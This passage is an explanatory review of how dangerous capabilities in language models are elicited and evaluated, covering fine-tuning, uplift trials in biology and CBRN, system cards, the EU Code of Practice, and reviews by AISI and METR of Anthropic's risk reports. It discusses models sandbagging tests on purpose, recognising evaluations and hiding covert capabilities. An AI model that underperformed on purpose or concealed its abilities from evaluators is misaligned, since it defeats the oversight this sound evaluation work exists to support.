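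Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, sought more direct evidence by having a chat model, Llama 2 7B, answer 1,000 requests and checking how highly the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, "However" and the openings of refusals, while facts tended to appear where the two models agreed. Lin and colleagues then tested base models without changing their weights, using a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. Strong base models given this prompt matched or beat some chat versions on a broad set of instructions.

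Both studies were influential, but neither shows that post-training leaves ability unchanged. In the token study, the base model was given the chat model's answer so far at each position, including any good decisions the chat model had already made. Zhang and colleagues also showed, with a hybrid of a base model and a trained one, that a few tokens can matter a great deal. LIMA's main evidence is weak for a different reason, because it consists of people's preferences between answers.

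*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) shows that preferences can be misleading. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of GSM8K right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers with LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. The researchers also sorted the mistakes by type. About 100 examples removed most of the formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to thousands. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

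Slow improvement is weaker evidence of teaching than it looks, however, because examples differ in how much they convey. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to unlock a multiple-choice ability that they knew was there. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore count bits instead of examples. They define the complexity of a task T, at a performance level δ and given a model with weights θ, as

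C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program can contain a prompt, some training data or a set of new weights, so the same scale measures both prompting and fine-tuning. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for many hard tasks, a short program reaches a high score once it has access to a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

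Some of these limits are low. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the base model Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. About 500 bytes raised the smaller Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of English-to-French translation. As a control, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to a copy of Olmo3 7B with random weights. Its best maths score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model, so the adaptation methods cannot have supplied most of the ability.

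Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a model can need little information to reach a good score and far more to reach the best one. A related disagreement is about where to look for superficial changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted as superficial only what a model gains from a change to its output layer. Such a change made answers more orderly and sometimes more accurate, but was not enough for reasoning tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found other programs that were shorter and scored higher, and they see no reason to restrict superficial changes to that layer.

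The reply is fair, but it defends a weaker claim than the one in LIMA. It allows post-training to teach a good deal, provided that much of the performance was already easy to get from the pretrained model. The researchers' own results also show a gap that is hard to dismiss. Even with programs of several gigabytes, the best maths score they could get from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% from the post-trained version. Either post-training added ability, or their search fell far short of the best the pretrained model could do. SmolLM3's developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which makes some new learning likely.

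### What this predicts for the alignment tax

If post-training only changes which formats a model uses, a little elicitation should restore most of any drop in score. Llama 3's recovery on arithmetic with eight worked examples fits this, as do attempts to delete knowledge on purpose. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied three "unlearning" methods, meant to make a model forget selected facts, to Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on others that can't be inferred from them. The model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. If training aimed at erasing knowledge mostly hides it, ordinary post-training seems unlikely to erase much by accident. But facts learned in later fine-tuning seemed harder to recover, so recently acquired abilities may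 be easier to erase.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a case in which post-training made answers worse while the relevant information stayed in the model. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training lowered the answers' d′ (the distance between the evidence for the two kinds of text, in standard deviations) by 0.34 on average. With negated statements, by contrast, post-training repaired the bad answers of several base models, though probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model.

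The authorship result is a less clear example of hidden ability, because simple word-count classifiers also separated the texts well. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can exploit any difference between the texts that the network preserves, whether or not the model could use that difference to reach a judgment. Laubrock also traced the worse answers to early layers in the two models with published intermediate stages, so the change affected more than the last steps before the output.

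Several results count against the prediction that little is lost. Yue and colleagues found problems that a base model could solve with enough attempts but its reinforcement-trained version could not. Bansal and colleagues found that supervised tuning on maths lowered their model's scores on unrelated tests. The chat version of Mistral 7B stayed overconfident even with a plainer prompt. None of these experiments tested whether a short round of fine-tuning would restore the score, so the losses could still be shallow, though the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that they are.

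Undoing a change can take far more information than making it. A one-line command can delete a file that took months to write. So even if 545 bytes are enough to turn a base model into a competent solver of word problems, they may not be enough to repair the damage from a similar change. For a user who has only the chat model, a better measure of the lasting tax would be the length of the shortest program that restores the chat model to the base model's best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-trained models did better than their base models on maths and instruction following, even with very short programs, so there is no sign of a lasting tax on those tasks. But the developers had trained the models on those tasks, and a tax is more likely to appear on tasks they had neglected.

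### Signs that an ability was already there

No single test shows whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, but a few pieces of evidence together can make a strong case that the ability was already there. One is that fine-tuning needed only a small amount of data, preferably measured in bits. Another is that performance leveled off quickly. If it is still climbing after thousands of examples, some of the later gain is probably new learning, even if the early gain was not.

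The training examples should not contain what the test asks for, because even one example may teach it, as happened with noughts and crosses in the auditing game. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using independent facts. Learning when one treaty was signed does not help a model date an unrelated earthquake, so a correct answer about the earthquake must come from what the model already knew. They consider this test more informative than the speed of relearning, because nobody knows how fast a model that had never known the facts would learn them. Skills are harder to separate than facts, since practice at addition may help with multiplication. An evaluator can still train on one subject and test on another, but a failure to improve on the second proves little, because training can unlock one hidden ability and leave others locked, as it did with the sandbagging model Oak.

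To address the problem of relearning speed, an evaluator can give the same training to a control model that lacks the ability and compare the gains. If 50 examples take the chat model from 55 to 80 on the chemistry test and the control from 30 to 34, the examples probably taught very little chemistry. If the control also gains 25 points, they may have taught a great deal. Suitable controls are hard to find. A model with random weights can't read the questions, so its failure shows only that the training did not teach everything from scratch. A similar model whose pretraining text contained no chemistry would be much more informative, but few evaluators have one.

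The original model is a useful upper reference point. Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so that any general benefit of practice affected both. Guessing can inflate this ratio, the recovery rate, on multiple-choice tests. If the original scores 80% on a four-option test, a model that guesses every answer will have a recovery rate of about 31%.

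## Whose skill and resources a dangerous-capability evaluation should represent

An attacker who trains a model on 50 examples doesn't care whether the examples revealed an old ability or taught a new one. A safety evaluation should measure how much a particular person could get out of the model with the means that person has. A model's maximal performance always depends on the effort put into getting it, so an evaluator has to choose whose effort to imitate. The right choice depends on the decision the evaluation will inform.

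If a developer plans to offer a model through its own website, outsiders will be able to write prompts, build scaffolds and try many times, but they won't be able to retrain the weights, and they will have to get past the developer's filters. The developer needs to know the best score such an outsider could reach. If the developer plans to publish the weights, or thinks somebody may steal them, the score that matters is higher, because whoever has the weights can also fine-tune the model, train away its refusals and run it without filters.

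To assess the risk of accidents in ordinary use, an evaluation should measure typical performance under the product's usual settings, including rare failures. If an office assistant deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a million tasks would produce about 100 such failures. Better elicitation helps little here, and could hide the problem if the improved prompt made the assistant more careful than it is in daily use.

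The hardest claim to support is that a model cannot do a task, because it requires an upper bound on the model's ability. Proving that a model can do the task takes only one sound success. A failure shows only that one protocol didn't work, so anyone who claims the model can't do the task has to argue that nobody in the relevant group would find a protocol that does.

### Stand-ins for the attacker

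Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how such an argument could work. The evaluator first picks a measure of risk, such as the number of security holes a coding model plants in a company's software each month. The evaluator then builds a safer task that resembles the harmful one, gets the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate how bad things could get in real use.

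The estimate is an upper bound only if the evaluator replaces every untrusted person and model with a stand-in at least as dangerous, which the post calls a bounding adversary. A red team stands in for human attackers. In the post's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists shouldn't be able to either.

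AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists three ways attackers differ: their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and the computation available to them. A red team should match the attacker in all three, because strength in one may not make up for weakness in another. For example, prompt engineers who don't know chemistry may not notice which of a model's ten answers is right, and chemists may never think of building a scaffold. Computation is the easiest to match, since AISI's tests show that a larger token budget alone can raise hacking scores considerably.

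If a model might do badly in the test but well in use, evaluators also need a substitute for the model. One candidate is a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow all instructions. Redwood Research argues that this training removes any unwanted behavior that appears during it. If the training includes some dangerous tasks, a model that is reluctant to do harm will hold back on them, and the training will correct this. But a model that holds back on only a few strategically important tests might never do so in training.

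The other candidate is a model fine-tuned on the dangerous task itself. This works only if the model also holds back on the training examples and the training signal can distinguish a poor attempt from a good one. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five picked at random and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on just one of the ten, there is an even chance that the training set doesn't include that task. Human demonstrations can also be a poor guide to a model's best strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so training an agent to imitate people might make it worse.

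The post's author doubted that models of the time could hold back so selectively, and therefore thought that prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. Such doubt is harder to justify now that o3 has apparently failed a chemistry test on purpose.

### Margins for methods that improve later

A red team's result holds only for the methods available at the time. After a release, people publish better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods, and no red team can replicate the work of the whole research community. Redwood Research suggests forecasting these improvements and repeating the test as methods advance. Lone attackers will mostly depend on published methods, which the red team can also read, so the red team should stay ahead of them. But once the weights are public or stolen, the developer no longer controls the model and cannot undo the release if a later test shows the model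 is dangerous.

Between tests, the developer needs a safety margin. Let Ĉ be the red team's score, u the amount by which the team probably fell short of the true ceiling, r the expected gain per month from better methods, and t the number of months before the developer can test again and respond. If L is the score at which the model would be dangerous, the developer needs

Ĉ + u + rt < L.

Suppose L is 60, Ĉ is 45, u is 5 and r is 1. With a new test every three months, the left side is 53 and the model passes. If the developer publishes the weights and expects attackers to use them for two years, the left side is 74 and the same model fails.

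Assuming a steady monthly gain is crude, because elicitation can improve in jumps. AISI cites research in which elicitation raised performance as much as training with five to 20 times more computation would have. Better elicitation could therefore eliminate the safety margin of a developer whose model was trained with a tenth of the computation thought to make a model dangerous. AISI also hopes that elicitation experiments can help with forecasting, since later models may do routinely what today's models do only with laborious methods.

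### Whether to test the base model too

Some people in AI safety want evaluators to test the base model as well as the finished one. They fear that preference training teaches a model to stop showing an ability without removing it. One of them compares this to training a chess program by rewarding it for close games but penalising it for winning. The program would lose every game, though it might need considerable skill to keep the games close.

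The analogy is a good argument against trusting the finished model's score, but a weaker one for testing the base model. The program may have acquired much of its skill during the same training that taught it to lose, in which case the earlier version would lack that skill. Testing the base model can therefore reveal an ability that training only concealed, but not one that training also strengthened.

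Critics of the proposal reply that developers want their models to be good at software and at long autonomous tasks, so they train models to improve these abilities and have no reason to hide them. The critics also expect base models to do badly on long, open-ended tasks even with careful prompting. They accept that a chat model may refuse or make little effort on tasks that look malicious, such as helping with biological weapons. For those tasks they would test a helpful-only model, perhaps with a little extra fine-tuning.

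Most of the chess games in a base model's training data are in a standard notation, so a prompt in that notation should elicit better chess than a conversation would. Prompts formatted like the training documents may also be better at eliciting other knowledge the model learned from them. Training a helpful-only model also carries a risk, because it produces a capable model that refuses nothing.

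On long tasks, the evidence supports the critics of testing base models. METR's agent did far worse with GPT-4's base model than with a post-trained version, and better prompting would have had to close a large gap. The case for base models is stronger on short questions, since Yue and colleagues' base models eventually overtook their trained versions at maths. Testing the base model is therefore an easy additional check when a test of hazardous knowledge has short answers. A high score would be cause for concern whatever the chat model scored, but a low score might mean only that the prompt hadn't made the task clear to the base model.

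If the worry is deliberate sandbagging, testing a helpful-only model isn't enough either. The evaluator should also fine-tune it on the task, as in AISI's auditing game.

### What a model adds to what people can do

A red team's score doesn't reveal how much an attacker needed the model. Uplift studies address this by having people attempt a task with and without one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. If H, A and B are the scores in these three conditions, they define

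uplift U = B / H, and synergy S = B / max(H, A).

A U of 3 means people did three times as well with the model. An S below 1 means the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new group of people capable of harm. In a small study, the lack of successes might also be bad luck, since the true success rate could still be nearly 4% when none of 76 people succeed.

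Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a study with all three conditions. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest, with either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models of 2025. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models as well. The paper describes participants with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds. The ratio of accuracies is about three and a half. About 90% of the participants who used models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

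The models often did better alone than with the participants. The table also includes a harmless medical task from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Model alone | People using models |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology questions | 49.2% (best model) | 25.3% |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory knowledge) | 60.5% (best model) | 42.2% |
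| Questions on human pathogens | 41.1% (average model) | 41.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.1% (best model) | 27.8% |
| Naming a relevant medical condition | 94.9% (average of three models) | under 34.5% |

In the first two rows, synergy is only 0.51 and 0.70. A novice who copied the best model's answers would have done much better, though they wouldn't have known in advance which model was best. Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest exception. It is also the test for which a few participants found full questions online, so internet access may explain part of their lead.

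Bean and colleagues' study shows where a model's ability gets lost when people use it. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used a language model, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Given the whole description, the models named at least one relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversations with participants they did so in only 66% to 73%, partly because people left out important details. Participants then omitted many of the models' correct suggestions from their own answers, and they did worse than the group without an assigned model. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated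 by a language model. The simulated patients did better than real people and predicted their results poorly, so evaluators can't rely on them as a cheaper substitute.

For a company offering medical advice, the users' score of under 34.5% is the relevant one, and quoting the 95% would be seriously misleading. For misuse, the average user's score is less reassuring, because attackers may be more persistent than study participants and one who learns to use the model well is enough to cause harm. An uplift study meant for safety should therefore report its best participants' results as well as the average.

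### From answers on a screen to work in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether help from models carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, the novices worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The main test was whether participants completed all three core tasks, and 5.2% of those with models did, compared with 6.6% of those without. On one of these tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

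So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence about uplift in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps.

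Whether this is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing studies to detect the smallest uplift of concern, and give five times as an example. The pooled estimate makes an uplift that large unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a doubling. A fivefold threshold may also be too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Such estimates are rough, but a developer can use them to decide before a trial which results would change its plans.

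Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice had also held novices back. Many people had taken the trial as evidence that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. For one task, participants had to choose the right materials before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials, and often used those instead. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

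A trial of this sort measures a model's maximum capability combined with its users' ability to draw on it, as METR (2026) points out in a post by one of the trial's senior authors. It may therefore underestimate what people will do once they have more practice or better tools. For example, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Trials are also slow, and four leading models came out while this one was running. METR proposes running them perhaps twice a year as a check on faster tests, but only where a developer can still tighten its safeguards after release, which excludes models with published weights.

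### Choosing the comparison and the threshold

Two evaluators can reach different verdicts from the same data if they set different thresholds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study of an unreleased model with 527 participants, most of whom had a little relevant education. They wrote hypothetical attack plans in one of four areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Some used only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

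The experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level in the quality of their instructions, depending on the area. If the evaluation had measured only whether the model could give expert instruction, all four areas would have exceeded the 10% threshold. Gupta and colleagues mainly tested whether the model improved on what people could do with the internet, and only the radiological plans passed their threshold for that.

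They counted an improvement as uplift only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. In at least one area, the model made one kind of plan significantly better and the other significantly worse. The rule would count this as no uplift, although an attacker could use the model only where it helped. By contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so safety studies should correct less strictly for multiple comparisons and have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. That seems right for a first screening, though a developer might reasonably want stronger evidence before cancelling a release.

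Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model further and updating its filters, and the model then no longer exceeded the thresholds. The later result is good evidence of what people could do with the model through Amazon, but much weaker evidence of what someone with the weights could do, because they could leave out the filters and perhaps undo the training.

An evaluation can also use another model, rather than the internet, as its baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological task, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a rival model. This comparison suits a developer deciding whether its own release would add to the danger, since an attacker who can already use Kimi K3 gains little from an equally helpful model. But small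 increases can accumulate. If each of ten successive models gives 10% more help than the one before, the last gives about 2.6 times as much as the original model, even though no single comparison looks alarming.

### One model and three attackers

In the invented example below, a developer uses harmless tasks that resemble parts of a cyberattack and considers a score of 60 dangerous. The scores already include an allowance for what the red teams may have missed. The developer expects better methods to add two points a month.

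| Attacker | Means | Score without the model | Score with the model | Expected after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A weekend with the public product | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Skilled team | A custom scaffold and thousands of attempts through the public product | 25 | 49 | 61 |
| Well-funded group | The weights, fine-tuning and no filters | 62 | 71 | 83 |

A developer that tests only novices will conclude that the model is safe by a wide margin. The skilled team also scores below 60 today, but would pass 60 within six months. If the developer repeats the test every three months, it can expect a score of 55 at the next test, so it could reasonably offer the model through its website and keep testing. Given these scores, it should not publish the weights, because a group that had them would score 71 immediately. It would also need security good enough to stop such a group from stealing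 the weights.

Ranking the groups by how much the model adds changes the order. Novices have the highest uplift ratio, at 3, but still fail at most of the tasks. The skilled team gains the most points, 24, which moves it from well below the danger line to fairly near it. The well-funded group gains only nine and was already above the line. A developer concerned about who could newly become dangerous should therefore worry most about the skilled team, even though the well-funded group has the highest score.

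None of these scores would help a company decide whether to let the same model manage its files. The company would need to run the model on many ordinary tasks, under its usual settings, and count the mistakes.

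## How developers, evaluators and regulators handle elicitation

Outsiders know about elicitation at the leading developers mainly from what those companies publish. Companies usually release a model with a system card, a document describing the model and the tests they ran on it. The card includes only what the company chose to report, and its staff may have done more.

### What system cards report

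The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed about elicitation for their 2025 models. The institute found no mention of elicitation by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The other three reported the following, where "weapons tests" means tests relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

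| | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Weapons tests | Used where relevant, tests not specified | None listed |
| Tools | Weapons and hacking tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Scaffolds | Weapons and hacking tests | Used where relevant, tests not specified | Hacking, machine-learning research and deceptive-alignment tests |
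| Prompt work | Weapons tests, with prompts revised after studying failures | Used where relevant, tests not specified | Weapons and hacking tests |
| Attempts and budgets | Five attempts at long virology questions, flexible token limits in hacking tests | 12 attempts at hacking challenges | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests |

The vagueness in the OpenAI column matters because it makes a low score hard to interpret. A low GPT-5 score on a biology test would be fairly reassuring if it came from a version with no training to refuse. But if the ordinary chat model had simply declined to answer, the score would reveal very little about what the model knows.

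The companies' hacking scores are also hard to compare because the companies allow different numbers of attempts. A model that solves a task in 5% of its attempts has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. Google DeepMind handled budgets more carefully in its tests on machine-learning research. It reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours, so a reader can see whether the model did better with many short attempts or fewer long ones.

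None of the three entries in the institute's comparison includes a rule for scoring refusals, a check for sandbagging or an estimate of how much ability the tests missed. All three companies have released newer models since then, and their methods may have changed.

### Fine-tuning a model for the worst case

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested what people could do by retraining them. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking tasks, as a capable attacker might. They then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers.

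Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of capability in both areas. It might let people do slightly more in biology than the other open-weight models already did, but it did not advance much beyond them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. METR reviewed the study's methodology and published a summary in October 2025.

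This is a much better test of an open-weight model than prompting the finished product, and OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers. But the comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly. If its testers missed some of o3's ability, a model somewhat weaker than o3 could still be dangerous. The study also couldn't cover training methods invented after the release.

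### The EU's Code of Practice

In the European Union, elicitation is now part of how developers can show they are obeying the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code voluntary but thinks its safety chapter may influence what people expect of developers worldwide.

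A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can show compliance by other appropriate methods. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to using elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise both "under-elicitation" and deception by the model during tests, such as sandbagging. The examples given are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changes to computation, rate limits, scaffolds and tools. Signatories must put in at least enough effort to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic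 risk scenario" and to match the model's expected use, for example by giving it the same tools it will have in a planned product.

The first standard concerns what a realistic attacker could get out of the model, and the second is closer to typical performance. Requiring both is sensible, but the developer describes the risk scenario, which gives it a lot of influence over who counts as a relevant attacker. For example, a developer that assumes the attacker is a lone novice can stop eliciting after some simple prompting.

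The chapter is more specific about attackers when it covers the security of a developer's systems, describing outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. For elicitation, developers could similarly state how many people the imagined attacker has, what they know and how much computation they can buy, so that readers could at least dispute those assumptions.

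Under another appendix, evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safety restrictions, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They also need enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower scores. For most risks, giving them at least 20 business days is appropriate. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment.

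A new model qualifies for the exemption for similar models only if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences. If a developer elicits the new model's abilities poorly, the low scores may help to exempt it from the outside testing that could have exposed the mistake. The chapter partly guards against this by applying its evaluation rules to those benchmarks too and requiring the developer to leave a safety margin for measurement errors.

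The chapter's requirements also depend on how the Commission interprets "state of the art", defined there only as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The appendix on elicitation does not require developers to estimate how much ability their tests have missed, so a developer could follow it and still report a single score without indicating how much higher the model might score with more determined elicitation.

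### How AISI organises the work

AISI, an outside tester, has faced the same problem. Its staff found that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and did not transfer well between models or tasks, so lessons from one project were hard to use in the next. AISI therefore standardised its experiments with a checklist. This protocol also distinguishes attackers by skill, knowledge and computation.

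Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. The baseline shows how well the model does without the method under test, so researchers can measure any gain. Choosing the analysis in advance makes it harder to pick whichever comparison looks best afterwards, and a pilot can expose a broken tool before it ruins a long run. The checklist also covers fixing obvious failures, choosing suitable tools and trying prompting techniques until no useful ones remain.

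AISI's researchers report to their team which methods failed as well as which worked. AISI's stated reason is to avoid duplicated effort, but negative results also help in judging a low score. Suppose a model scores 20 on a hacking test. If the evaluators tried only two prompts, the model's ceiling could easily be far higher. If they tried 40 prompts and six scaffolds and nothing got above 20, a low ceiling is more likely. Outsiders who see only the final score can't tell these cases apart, so the practice mostly helps AISI's own researchers.

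UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute handled deadlines in its first year or so. It began with light automated tests, which took one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results were worrying or surprising, it moved on to custom elicitation and some testing by experts, and then, if necessary, to several weeks of intensive work. This saves effort on harmless models. But weak elicitation in the automated tests could produce an unremarkable score, and then nobody would do the further work that might have raised it. UK AISI recognised the risk of such false negatives and treated it as an open question.

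The institute also wrote its test designs, scoring rules and draft reports before it got access to a model. It fixed its general elicitation procedure in advance but left the final prompts and settings open, since researchers can't know which prompts will suit a model they haven't seen. Even so, it thought its methods had "a long way to go" before they came close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

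### When a low risk rating depends on limited ability

Anthropic publishes risk reports in addition to its system cards. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a catastrophe caused by misaligned models is unlikely, partly because the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The report lists as limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

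METR's staff reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

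A conclusion like this is only as reliable as the estimate of the models' maximum ability. As a rough model, the risk is the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Suppose these are 2%, 20% and 50%. The risk is then 0.2%. If better elicitation raised the first figure to 60%, the risk would be 6%, which is 30 times as high. If the safeguards also failed only 1% of the time, the risk would be 0.12%. Strong safeguards would therefore make an underestimate of ability much less serious, but Jurkovic and colleagues were not relying mainly on safeguards.

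The three chances are not independent either, because a misaligned model may have a reason to hide what it can do. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a model a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability, and any model without the ability scores low. If an honest model with the ability would score low only 10% of the time, a low score reduces the 30% to about 4%. If a sandbagging model would score low 70% of the time, a low score reduces it only to about 23%. Low scores are therefore the weakest evidence of limited ability for the models that people should worry about most. METR (2026) had warned in March that awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment of how well aligned Claude Opus 4.6 was.

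METR had earlier reached a similar conclusion about another risk, that of Anthropic's models automating research and development. Anthropic had argued in February that this risk was very low, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do such work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key area of research.

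The lack of public reports is meaningful evidence because, after a release, a great many people try to get useful work out of a model, using far more varied methods than any team of evaluators could. If none of them has reported getting it to automate a field of research, the ability is probably absent or very hard to bring out. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that outsiders can't use. As of 15 July 2026, the date the August report covers, Anthropic had an internal model that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The lack of reports is also weaker evidence about abilities that people would keep quiet about, such as help with a crime.

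Limited ability is becoming harder to rely on as evidence that a model is safe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that its models now score about as high as the tests can measure. A saturated test can show that a model is able to do the hardest tasks in the test, but not how much more it can do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

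### What outsiders can't check

METR saw much more evidence for its November review than for its October one. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and METR was very uncertain about how to interpret much of what it saw.

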